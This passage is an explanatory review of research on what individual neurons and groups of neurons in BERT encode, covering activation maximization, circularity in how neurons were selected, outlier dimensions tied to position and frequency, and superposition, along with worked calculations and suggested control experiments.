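The normalization may also help explain the unusually high learning rate. Baeumel and colleagues found that smaller rates did not converge, and they suspect the reason is that a single neuron has very little impact on the network. But LayerNorm also divides by the spread of the numbers it receives, so the larger the free vector, the less a given change to it matters. For example, if the 30,522 starting values have a standard deviation of 1, the vector $xE$ is typically about 175 times as long as the row for one token, and small updates will hardly move the embedding.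 The researchers' published code gives details such as the starting values.

They worked with the 30,522-number vector $x$ rather than the 768-number embedding because changing $x$ leaves the position and segment vectors as they are, and they wanted the method to capture meaning rather than position. This works only in part, since a free combination of 30,522 rows can probably imitate a position vector too. They compared inputs only after the embedding step because distances between one-hot vectors carry no information about meaning.

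Hugging Face's model code does not need to be changed. Its embedding step accepts a vector in place of a token number, so one can compute $xE$ separately and pass it in. The code then adds the position and segment vectors and normalizes the result.

### Why they let the input leave the vocabulary

Baeumel and colleagues know of only two earlier attempts to apply activation maximization to language models, and both forced the learned input to become real tokens. In one, *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze used a small model trained on image captions. They first tried learning embeddings without this constraint, but the results had an average similarity of just 0.24 to the nearest real word. They also noted that replacing the one-hot vector with a free vector can, as in the toy example, produce very large or negative entries that never occurred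 in training. They treated both as faults of the method and required real words instead.

Baeumel and colleagues treat the distance between a neuron's best input and real words as a finding about the neuron. If the best input lies between two words, or far from all of them, a method that accepts only words can't find it. Such a method will return a word for every neuron, even if the neuron has nothing to do with that word. They therefore left the input unconstrained and used no regularizer, a term that rewards an input for looking natural.

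### The cost of the two tests

Learning an input takes far more computation than feeding in the vocabulary, because each neuron requires its own series of updates. Baeumel and colleagues therefore randomly sampled a tenth of the output coordinates, 77 of the 768 in each of the twelve layers.

| | Vocabulary feeding | Learned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the 924 sampled neurons | 30,522 forward passes | 4.62 million updates |
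| Work for all 9,216 output coordinates | 30,522 forward passes | about 46 million updates |

An update also takes more computation than a forward pass, because it adds a backward pass to compute the gradient. Even if an update is counted as a single forward pass, learning inputs for a tenth of the neurons took about 150 times as much computation as finding the top tokens for all of them. The researchers say the method is infeasible for very large language models, and they published their learned inputs so that others working on BERT can reuse them.

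### Words reach about 3% of the possible activation

The learned inputs excited the neurons far more than any word did:

| Average over the sampled neurons | Learned input | Top token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation of the activation | 10.2 | 1.94 |
| Length of the embedding | 21.8 | 16.9 |

Dividing 1.28 by 42.5 gives about 3%, which Baeumel and colleagues describe as the share of a neuron's potential that words use. They argue that labelling a neuron with its top token therefore leaves out most of what the neuron responds to.

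They checked whether the learned inputs produce higher activations simply because they are longer. The learned inputs are 1.29 times as long as the top tokens, but their activations are 33 times as high. If a neuron's activation were proportional to input length, the extra length would raise it only from 1.28 to about 1.66, so the direction of the learned input must account for nearly all of the difference.

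Individual neurons vary widely around the average of 1.28. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so either a few neurons respond to their top token much more strongly than the rest, or some neurons stay below zero for every token in the vocabulary. The 3% is a ratio of two averages and may be far off for any particular neuron.

The gap narrows a little in the later layers. Activation falls by 1.87 per layer for learned inputs and by 0.03 for top tokens. If these declines are straight lines, activation drops from about 52.8 in the first layer to 32.2 in the twelfth for learned inputs, and from about 1.45 to 1.12 for top tokens. Top tokens would then produce about 2.7% of the activation from learned inputs in the first layer and 3.5% in the twelfth.

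The statistics for the top tokens are hard to reconcile. Baeumel and colleagues report a slope of −0.03 with a t-statistic of −8.78. (The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 are compatible with no trend.) But a slope of −0.03 across 924 neurons with a standard deviation of 1.94 should give a t-statistic of about −1.6. The same calculation for the learned inputs gives about −25.0, which agrees with the reported −25.09, so the problem seems confined to the top tokens. Perhaps the researchers left out some extreme neurons when fitting the line. The top-token activations may not decline across the layers at all, but that would not affect the gap between words and learned inputs.

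### The nearest word is not near

For each learned input, Baeumel and colleagues computed the cosine similarity to every token's embedding and kept the highest value. These values averaged 0.124, an angle of about 83 degrees. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees.

A typical learned input is no closer to its nearest token, out of 30,522, than "sofa" is to an ordinary unrelated word. This suggests that real words share a common direction in the embedding space, and that the learned inputs mostly lack it.

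The researchers list the three nearest words for a few neurons. These are the results for the output coordinate numbered 225 in the first and last layers:

| Layer | Nearest words to the learned input |
|---|---|
| 1 | swollen (0.12), triassic (0.12), skate (0.12) |
| 12 | contradictory (0.19), cerambycidae (0.17), conflicting (0.16) |

The words for layer 1 have nothing obvious in common, and all three are equally far from the learned input. For layer 12, "contradictory" and "conflicting" mean almost the same thing, but Cerambycidae, a family of beetles, ranks between them. The two synonyms are also weaker evidence of a contradiction neuron than they seem, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and a vector that happens to lie slightly towards one will usually lie slightly towards the other. Even the best match is weak. "Contradictory" has a similarity of 0.19,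 so the part of the learned input that points along it accounts for 0.19², or 3.6%, of the input's squared length.

The other published examples are no easier to label. In the last layer, the words nearest to neuron 574 are "overheard", "rfc" and "sioux", and those nearest to neuron 0 are "castile", "browser" and a Tibetan punctuation mark.

Similarity to the nearest word rises slightly across the layers, by about 0.005 per layer, and averages 0.159 in the twelfth. The test reported for this trend has 2,026 degrees of freedom, while the tests for both activation trends have 922, as expected for a straight line fitted to 924 neurons. The similarity test may have used a larger sample (2,028 neurons, or 169 per layer), or the number may be a mistake. Either way, 0.159 is within the range of unrelated words.

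A plot of the embedding space shows the same separation. Baeumel and colleagues made it using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The learned inputs and the real tokens appear in separate regions. The researchers judged this by eye and report no measurement of the gap, but vectors that form separate groups in such a plot are also separate in the full space.

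The two tests also usually give different words for the same neuron. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the learned input is not the top token, so the two match for only about three neurons in the sample. They do match in the toy example, where "sofa" is both the top token and the word nearest to three sofas minus one tariff. The toy neuron is linear, meaning that each unit of change in the input has the same effect everywhere. If BERT's neurons were linear and all embeddings had the same length, the nearest word and the top token would normally be the same. The mismatch suggests that a neuron's response to real words and its response to the learned input depend on different things. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the nearest word is meaningless as a label for a neuron.

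### From the measurements to the conclusion

The argument that single neurons do not encode words has four steps, although the researchers leave the second one unstated:

1. The input that excites a neuron most shows what the neuron encodes.
2. If a neuron encoded a word, that input would therefore be the word or something close to it.
3. The inputs that excite BERT's neurons most are not close to any word, and real words reach only about 3% of the same activation.
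4. So BERT's neurons do not encode words.

The measurements support step 3 well. Step 1 is an assumption from research on image models, and most of the argument depends on it. The conclusion also uses a stricter meaning of "encode" than any of the four in the opening section. For a neuron to encode "sofa" in this sense, no possible input can excite it much more than "sofa" does, including inputs that BERT never receives in practice.

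The results are not evidence against neurons having top tokens, since every neuron has one. The 3% figure shows only that a neuron's top token is far from the best possible input.

Whether the learned inputs rule out a neuron selective for "sofa" depends on what the neuron has to ignore. They do rule it out if the neuron must respond to little else of any kind. But people usually mean that it responds to "sofa" and to few other words, and the published averages don't show whether any neuron does. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1.28 for "sofa" and 0 for every other token, while another has 1.28 for "sofa" and 1.27 for thousands of other tokens. If a learned input drives both to 42.5, the highest activation from a word is 3% of that in each neuron, even though the first responds to no token except "sofa" and the second barely distinguishes "sofa" from thousands of others.

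Vocabulary feeding already records all 30,522 activations for each neuron, which is enough data to tell these cases apart. Comparing the gap between a neuron's highest and second-highest activations with the spread of the others would directly measure its selectivity among words. This would be more meaningful than a percentage of the maximum, because zero is not a natural baseline for an output coordinate. The feed-forward block adds a constant to each coordinate, and a different constant would change the percentage without changing how well the neuron separates one word from another.

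Readout also does not depend on the size of the maximum, because the average precision that Suau and colleagues used to identify expert units depends only on the order in which a neuron ranks sentences. A neuron that used 3% of its range for words could still rank every sentence about sofas first. The results on expert units and learned inputs are therefore compatible. Because Baeumel and colleagues did no ablations, their results do not weaken the evidence that a few hidden units affect answers about capitals or plurals.

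### Could a few word neurons have escaped?

At most one of the 924 neurons in the sample could have a learned input as close to a word as "sofa" is to "couch". The similarity between a neuron's learned input and the nearest word has a standard deviation of 0.02, and such a neuron would be about 27 standard deviations above the average. Two of them would by themselves push the standard deviation above 0.025. This limit matters because the view that some neurons stand for a single word needs only a few such neurons, which the average alone might not rule out.

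The experiment is strong evidence that few output coordinates have word-like learned inputs, but it can't show that none do, because it sampled only a random tenth of them. If ten of the 9,216 coordinates had such inputs, a sample of that size would miss all ten about a third of the time. A supporter of word neurons might expect only a handful, since Suau and colleagues found expert units for just 31 of 1,641 concepts in BERT-base.

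### Limits of the experiment

Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their learned inputs may be adversarial, meaning they exploit quirks of the network that real text never triggers. Gradient ascent may also have stopped at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the activation even though a better input exists elsewhere, perhaps closer to words. *Feature Visualization* warns that unconstrained activation maximization on image models produces noise that strongly activates the network, and recommends using a regularizer. In initial experiments with regularizers that pull the learned input towards real words, Baeumel and colleagues saw signs of higher similarity, but they left a full test to later work.

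They also tested words only in isolation. In practice, BERT almost never receives a single word between two markers, and they do not know whether the findings hold when a word appears with others. They suggest that a neuron might instead stand for some other kind of linguistic knowledge, or for a unit larger or smaller than a word. They think BERT probably distributes information about words over many neurons, and they went on to learn inputs for groups of neurons.

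They also maximized activation only in the positive direction, a gap they do not discuss. If an output coordinate identified "sofa" by an unusually low activation, gradient ascent would move away from "sofa". *Feature Visualization* points out that the same kind of optimization can produce very negative examples as well as very positive ones. Producing the negative examples for the same 924 BERT neurons would take another 4.62 million updates. Finding the token with the lowest activation would take no extra runs, because vocabulary feeding already records it.

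## How many neurons it takes to encode a word

Even if no single neuron encodes a word, a group of neurons might. In the same 2023 study, Baeumel and colleagues learned inputs that excite groups of neurons, and these inputs often resembled words. When they used one method to choose groups of 250 neurons, the token nearest to the learned input was the intended word for 67 of 100 words, but with groups of 10 it almost never was. They suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

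The experiment shows that gradient ascent on BERT can end near a word, which the single-neuron results had left in doubt. It is much weaker evidence about how many neurons it takes to encode a word, because each group consisted of the neurons that responded most to the word the researchers hoped to recover.

### Choosing the groups

The researchers drew 80 of the 100 target words at random from the vocabulary, leaving out items with non-Latin characters. They picked the other 20 by hand so that the set would contain some common words. They then fed BERT each word on its own and selected the $k$ neurons that mattered most for it, with $k$ set to 10, 100, 250 or 450.

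They ranked the neurons in two ways. The raw version (they call it "absolute") uses the activation $a_{w,i}$ of neuron $i$ for the word $w$ as it stands. The relative version divides it by the highest activation that any vocabulary item produces in that neuron:

$$a^{\text{rel}}_{w,i} = \frac{a_{w,i}}{a_i^{\max}}$$

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "crowd" and 8.0 for its top token, while another has 0.9 for "crowd" and 1.0 for its top token. The first neuron ranks higher in the raw version, but the second ranks higher in the relative version, with a score of 0.9 against 0.25, because "crowd" activates it almost as strongly as its top token does.

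Ranking by raw activation favours neurons that activate strongly for many different words, a problem Dai and colleagues had already encountered with hidden units.

For each group $I$, gradient ascent then looked for one free input $x$ with the highest average activation over the group:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I} a_i(x)$$

Both versions average raw activations, so they differ only in which neurons they select. The other settings are the same as for single neurons.

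### Larger groups lead back to the word

The last column gives the average activation for the learned input divided by the average activation for the target word.

| Ranking | Neurons | Similarity to target | Target is nearest | Target in nearest 20 | Activation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 0.015 | 1% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Raw | 100 | 0.140 | 22% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Raw | 250 | 0.198 | 36% | 59% | 2.3 |
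| Raw | 450 | 0.263 | 53% | 66% | 1.9 |
| Relative | 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 2% | 8.3 |
| Relative | 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 63% | 2.8 |
| Relative | 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Relative | 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 68% | 1.7 |

Picking the right word out of 30,522 candidates two times in three is far above chance. For many of these groups, gradient ascent also stays out of regions without words, even without a regularizer. This addresses a possible concern about the single-neuron experiment, that gradient ascent on BERT always drifts into such regions.

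For "crowd", the tokens nearest to the learned input were "crowd" (0.38), "crowds" (0.23), "audience" (0.23) and "audiences" (0.19). For "hilltop", they were "hilltop" (0.28), "rooftop" (0.20), "horizon" (0.18) and "buckingham" (0.18). Baeumel and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the groups of 250. As with "contradictory" and "conflicting" in the single-neuron results, the related words add little to the evidence.

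The target word can be the nearest token to the learned input and still be far from it. At the best average similarity, 0.266, only about 7% of the learned input's squared length lies along the direction of the target word. By comparison, "sofa" and "pillows" have a similarity of 0.33.

In the relative version, the activation gap falls from 33-fold for single neurons to 1.7-fold for groups of 450. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that words may be suitable interpretations for some groups. But the gap should narrow somewhat whatever the neurons encode. An input that drives one neuron to 42 is chosen for that neuron alone, while an input for 450 neurons has to trade off their activations against each other, and LayerNorm limits the length of its embedding.

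### Where the estimate of 250 to 450 comes from

The lower end of the range comes from the jump in recovery between 100 and 250 neurons. The upper end comes only from the relative version, where the share of words recovered fell from 67% with 250 neurons to 65% with 450. This is a difference of two words in 100, and each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The fall from 75% to 68% in the nearest-20 test is somewhat better evidence of a decline. In the raw version, both rates were still rising at 450 neurons, the largest group tested, and average similarity was still rising in both versions. The data therefore don't establish an upper limit.

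"Cluster" is also a misleading word for such a group. If each of the 30,522 tokens had its own group of 250 among the 9,216 output coordinates, the average coordinate would belong to about 828 groups. Each word would then correspond to a pattern across neurons that are shared with hundreds of other words, which fits the researchers' belief that BERT distributes information about words.

They are more definite about small groups, and write that words are "certainly not encoded within 10 or less neurons". The results for $k = 10$ are very poor, but they cover only the ten neurons that a word excites most, by either ranking. The experiment did not test groups of ten neurons chosen for how well they distinguish the word from others, or for their effect on BERT's predictions, and such groups might do better.

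### The charge of circularity

Baeumel and colleagues anticipate the objection that their selection is circular. They reply that the experiment is meant to test whether the method can produce word-like inputs when it should, and give some insight into how many neurons together encode a word.

The reply works for the first purpose, just as you can test a metal detector by burying a coin and searching where you buried it. It works less well for the second, because choosing neurons by their response to "crowd" builds information about "crowd" into the group. Larger groups contain more of that information, so better recovery with larger groups may not tell us anything about how BERT stores words.

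They make the problem worse by conjecturing that when the learned input misses the target word completely, the group did not encode the word. The experiment then can't test whether the method detects encoding, because success counts as evidence that a group encodes a word and failure counts as evidence that it doesn't. They also overstate how complete the failures are. They describe the target as not at all similar to the learned input in the remaining 33% of cases, but in 8 of those 33 the target was among the 20 nearest tokens.

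Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain scans. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues selected small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently to different conditions, then used the activity in those volumes to predict what task a person was doing and what kind of object they were looking at. Because they had used all the data for the selection, accuracy was above 90% for both. Replacing the brain data with random numbers gave equivalent results. When they made the selection independent of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real data, they could no longer predict the task, but they could still predict the kind of object with about 75% accuracy.

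Brain scans are noisy, and circular selection picks up noise that happens to favour the hypothesis. BERT's activations have no such noise, but groups of its neurons can still lead back to a word for purely geometric reasons. The way to check for this is again to run the same analysis on material without meaning.

### What happens with numbers that mean nothing

The following calculation is new and does not come from Baeumel and colleagues. It replaces BERT with a much simpler network that rotates an input of 768 numbers into 768 activations, leaving lengths and angles unchanged. For any input, the mask is a list with a 1 for each of the $k$ largest activations and a 0 for each of the others. Among all inputs of a given length, the one that gives those $k$ neurons the highest average activation is the one whose activations point in the direction of the mask. Its similarity to the original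 input is therefore the similarity between the mask and the original activations.

Suppose four neurons have activations (3, 2, −1, −2). The mask for $k = 1$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), and its similarity to the activations is 0.71. The similarity rises to 0.83 for $k = 2$, then falls to 0.54 for $k = 3$ and 0.24 for $k = 4$ as the mask adds neurons with negative activations. An intermediate $k$ gives the highest similarity here, regardless of what the activations represent.

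For $d$ random activations that follow a bell curve around 0, the similarity is approximately

$$\cos(k) \approx \frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{p}}, \qquad p = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \varphi(t) = \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $t$ is the cutoff, in standard deviations, that a share $p$ of the activations exceeds. With $d = 768$ and $k = 250$, $p$ is 0.326, $t$ is about 0.45 and $\varphi(t)$ is about 0.36, which gives 0.63. The highest value, 0.64, comes at about $k = 207$.

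| Neurons in the group | Mask similarity, 768 neurons to choose from | Mask similarity, 9,216 to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 450 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Anderson and Berg (2017) derived a similar result in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*. They replaced each number in a long random vector with 1 or −1, depending on its sign, and showed that the new vector is only about 37 degrees from the old one, a similarity of 0.80. Two unrelated random vectors of that length are nearly perpendicular, so keeping only the signs preserves much of a vector's direction.

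BERT preserves a good deal of information about its input, although it is not a rotation. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found that the layer outputs of BERT-base uncased stay close to their input embeddings up to the fourth layer. At the last layer, a learned linear map still identified 93% of the tokens, although by their gradient measure each token contributed a median of only 10.7% to the vector at its position. Identifying a token meant picking it out of those in the same text, 58 on average, which is much easier than picking it out of BERT's vocabulary of 30,522.

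An example in *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) compares a word's layer outputs with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. For "prepare" in a sentence about hot air balloons, the embeddings nearest to the first layer's output were "prepare", "prepares", "preparing" and "prepared". At the twelfth layer, the nearest three were special markers used by BERT, and "prepare" was tenth. Both studies used complete layer outputs, and there may be less information about the word's identity at the earlier point where Baeumel and colleagues read their neurons.

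### How well the calculation fits

If each group came from a single layer, the calculation would predict a rise up to about 200 neurons and a decline by the time the group reaches 450. The relative version roughly fits this pattern, with 0%, 48%, 67% and 65% of the words recovered. Dividing by each neuron's maximum puts the neurons on a similar scale, which the calculation assumes. The raw version does not fit because its recovery rate rises from 36% to 53% between 250 and 450 neurons. The average similarities do not fit either, because they rise over the same interval in both versions.

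If the groups came from all twelve layers, mask similarity would keep rising until about 2,500 neurons. This would fit the raw version and the average similarities, but wouldn't explain why the relative version levels off. Baeumel and colleagues don't say which pool they used, but the activations they report suggest it was all twelve layers. The 450 neurons in the raw version had an average activation of 0.77 for their word, while the average neuron in the earlier sample reached only 1.28 for the token that activated it most, out of 30,522. Such a strong response to an arbitrary word is more plausible in 5% of all neurons than in 59% of one layer.

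The calculation also fails badly for the smallest groups. In the simple network, ten neurons from one layer would give a similarity of 0.29, enough to easily pick out the original among random vectors. In BERT, they gave almost nothing. Something other than the geometry of masks must explain the difference. BERT's nonlinear layers probably let gradient ascent find inputs that are far from any word but excite the ten neurons about eight times as strongly as the word does.

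So the calculation doesn't fully explain the results, but it shows that recovery can improve with group size, and even peak at a few hundred neurons, when the vector being recovered has no meaning. Anyone estimating how many neurons encode a word has to rule out this effect.

### Controls that would decide

The most direct control is to repeat the experiment with non-words. One could draw 100 random vectors with the same average and spread as real embeddings, feed each to BERT in place of a word, select the 250 neurons it excites most, and learn an input for that group. A non-word counts as recovered if the learned input is closer to it than to the other 99 or to any real token. If non-words are recovered about as often as words (67%), the experiment measures how well a few hundred activations identify any input. If most non-words are not recovered, the case that these groups have something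 to do with words becomes much stronger. Midpoints between two unrelated words would be a harder test because they lie nearer to the real vocabulary than random vectors do.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained classifiers to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and then to read labels assigned to words at random. A classifier with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so most of its accuracy did not require grammatical information. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real labels but only 71.2% on the random ones. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents this difference as the baseline for claims about what a model represents.

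Running the group experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights would show whether recovery depends on training. Neither control needs much compute, since one hundred groups at 5,000 updates each take 500,000 updates, about a ninth of what the researchers used for single neurons.

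## The view that a neuron carries a mixture, or something other than words

Researchers have suggested that a neuron in BERT may encode something other than a word, such as the position or frequency of a token, a pattern smaller or larger than a word, or several unrelated things at once. They have also suggested that a single neuron doesn't encode anything we can name, because concepts correspond to weighted combinations of neurons. These suggestions don't exclude one another, since different neurons may well do different things.

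The evidence from BERT covers position, frequency, and combinations of neurons that match words and sentence patterns. Labels that are logical formulas come from studies of an image classifier and an older text model. The theory of how several concepts can share a neuron comes mostly from studies of very small networks, and most work on sparse autoencoders uses models that generate text.

### Position and frequency

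A few of BERT's output coordinates take extreme values on almost any text. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and collected 3.68 million vectors from its layers. Coordinate 557 had the lowest value of the 768 coordinates in 96.6% of these vectors, compared with about 0.13% expected by chance.

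They trace this to the vector that BERT adds to mark a token's position. The vector for the first position has its lowest number at coordinate 557, while the vectors for other positions, for segments and for tokens have no such extreme. The first position always holds the start marker, so BERT may have learned the value to set that marker apart. They argue that the extreme value then spreads to every token because LayerNorm multiplies a coordinate by the same learned factor at all positions. The factor for coordinate 557 is among the six largest in the first normalization of each of the first ten layers.

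Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. They measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by its weight, which avoids the problem of scale that Sajjad and colleagues found in rankings by weight alone. Coordinate 557 contributed the most in every layer. But the classifier had no constant term, and a coordinate that is large and nearly the same for every token could have served that purpose. Coordinate 557's high contribution is therefore weak evidence that it carries information about position.

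Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained RoBERTa from scratch twice, with and without position vectors, and only the version with them developed an extreme coordinate. But without position vectors, RoBERTa can't distinguish one word order from another, and its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) was 354 instead of 4.3. The extreme coordinate may be missing because the model learned so little.

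Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found two such coordinates in BERT-base uncased, numbers 308 and 381. They looked for coordinates whose learned scale and offset in the final normalization were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. They then switched a coordinate off by setting its scale and offset to zero in all twelve layers, changing 24 of BERT's 110 million parameters. Luo and colleagues report a different coordinate, 557, but the results don't conflict, because Kovaleva and colleagues note that even two releases of the same BERT-base configuration have their extreme coordinates in different places.

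*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on the same two coordinates. The table combines Kovaleva and colleagues' results on predicting hidden words with Puccetti and colleagues' results on MNLI, a task in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither.

| Coordinates switched off | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on MNLI |
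|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 84.5% |
| Two at random | 2.31 | 84.5% |
| 308 | 3.32 | 81.4% |
| 381 | 2.44 | 73.2% |
| 308 and 381 | 4.53 | 58.4% |

A loss of 2.30 means that BERT typically gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 10, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1 in 93. This is a very large effect for two coordinates, given that removing about 400 from a single layer of multilingual BERT often didn't increase its errors, though here the same two are missing from every layer and the model has to guess words it can't see.

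Other coordinates can replace these two during training. When Kovaleva and colleagues switched off both before training BERT on each task, instead of afterwards, BERT lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT and found that the size of the activation at both coordinates, 308 and 381, correlates with a token's frequency in the training data far more than at random coordinates. For 308, the correlation is strong in the first layers and fades towards the last. For 381, it peaks in the middle layers, where switching the coordinate off also does the most damage. With both switched off, BERT predicts common tokens even more often and rare ones even less. It also loses an attention pattern in which many positions take most of their information from the start marker, the end marker and punctuation.

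Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes the extreme coordinates by training three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. The first model's text had an end marker after every sentence. Removing the coordinate this model depended on most lowered its MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had about a tenth as many end markers, and its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. The third model's text had random rare tokens in place of many of the common ones, and its accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%. The third result supports the frequency explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that this model was also worse to begin with. The second result fits less well, because making one of the most frequent tokens rarer left the model more dependent on a single coordinate.

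Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT because the start marker is both extremely common and always first. Puccetti and colleagues recomputed their correlations without the markers and found the same overall trend, so the markers alone don't explain the correlation with frequency. They think position and frequency may each be part of the explanation.

Either way, these coordinates don't encode words. A coordinate that tracks frequency can't distinguish "sofa" from equally common words. Luo and colleagues also set coordinate 557 to zero in BERT's finished vectors, then used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose slightly, from 67.5% to 68.4%, even though BERT apparently depends on such coordinates to work properly.

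Vocabulary feeding can't detect a position neuron, since it puts every token in the same position. It could detect a frequency neuron from the activations it already collects, if someone correlated each neuron's 30,522 activations with the tokens' frequencies. But position and frequency have so far explained only a few extreme coordinates, and the other 760 or so in each layer need another explanation.

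### Pieces of words and patterns of words

The results of Baeumel and colleagues are evidence against neurons that encode word pieces such as "##ing". These pieces are in BERT's vocabulary, and the learned inputs were no closer to them than to whole words. But "walking" is a single token, so its ending has no token of its own. A neuron could therefore encode the suffix by responding to "walking", "sleeping" and every other "-ing" form, without having a learned input near any one token. The units that Niu and colleagues found for singular and plural are similar, since they follow a grammatical category that English often marks with an ending.

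A test that uses one token at a time cannot show that a neuron responds to a pattern of several tokens. If a neuron responds to a number followed by a unit of measurement, neither "56" nor "inches" alone will activate it much, and every token in the vocabulary may look like a poor match.

A more flexible way to label neurons is to let the label be a logical formula. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, start from a list of simple concepts and record, for each input, which concepts apply and whether the neuron is active. They score a label $L$ by how well it matches the inputs that activate the neuron:

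$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is active and } L \text{ is true}}{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is active or } L \text{ is true, or both}}$$

If a neuron is active on 40 sentences, the label is true of 50, and 30 sentences meet both conditions, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The search begins with single concepts, joins them with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and extends those in the same way.

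In an image classifier, the best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten terms raised the score to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, but not to football fields. "Bullring" was only the closest label on the list, and the top token for a BERT neuron can be misleading in the same way.

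The text model in the study, an older kind of network than BERT, judges whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. The formula for its unit 870 is true whenever the second sentence contains "dancing". If the first sentence doesn't contain "woman", the formula is also true when the second contains "eating", or when the first contains "man" and the second doesn't. Activity in this unit pushes the model towards answering "contradiction". Calling it a "man" neuron would leave out the difference between the two sentences, which is the part that matters.

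The formula for unit 870 scores only 0.12, so it leaves most of the unit's behaviour unexplained. For the text model as a whole, scores were still rising when formulas had more than 30 terms. A formula that long may fit a neuron well without helping a reader understand it much.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the method's labels describe only a neuron's highest activations. This objection applies mainly to the image classifier, where Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on the top 0.5% of its activations, whereas in the text model they counted any activation above zero. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only a few formulas at each step of the search can miss the best one.

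Mu and Andreas did not test BERT. Their method should transfer easily to BERT's hidden units, which are practically off when their activation is near zero. Output coordinates have no such natural cutoff, so a researcher would have to choose one, and the labels might depend on that choice.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons in the image classifier and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) presents it as the reason language models have polysemantic neurons.

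Suppose a network has to store three concepts, sofas, tariffs and Tuesdays, in two neurons. It can give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

$$w_{\text{sofa}} = (0.87,\ 0.5), \quad w_{\text{tariff}} = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \quad w_{\text{Tuesday}} = (0,\ -1)$$

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the concepts present, which gives the activations of the two neurons. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of those activations with the concept's direction and replacing any negative result with 0. Elhage and colleagues used this scheme in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where the directions are learned in training, along with an offset that is added to the dot product before negative results are replaced. The offset here is zero.

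| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sofa read back | Tariff read back | Tuesday read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tariff | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sofa and tariff | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept can be recovered perfectly when it is the only one active. When two are active at once, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well if the concepts seldom occur together, as is true of most words.

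Neuron 2 is polysemantic because it responds equally to sofas and tariffs, although the network as a whole keeps the two concepts apart. Sharing the same space causes interference between concepts. Before the negative numbers become 0, a sofa gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how such off-diagonal terms in a network's "interference matrix" grow as more concepts share the space.

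According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the directions in this kind of toy network can all be perpendicular as long as the network represents no more concepts than it has neurons. With more concepts, directions must overlap. A BERT layer passes on 768 numbers per token, so at most 768 directions can be perpendicular. If BERT had a separate direction for each of its 30,522 tokens, the great majority would have to overlap with others. These counts don't establish whether BERT has that many directions.

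A network can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, even when it has enough neurons to give each concept its own. This happens when the directions that represent concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two neurons can store two concepts in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, but the second neuron responds equally to both.

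*Toy Models of Superposition* finds that a small network often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single clear meaning, and notes that real networks show the same mix. The paper presents this result as likely to carry over to real models, but the exact geometry as much less certain to. If BERT has the same mix, some of its neurons could be selective for one concept while most are not.

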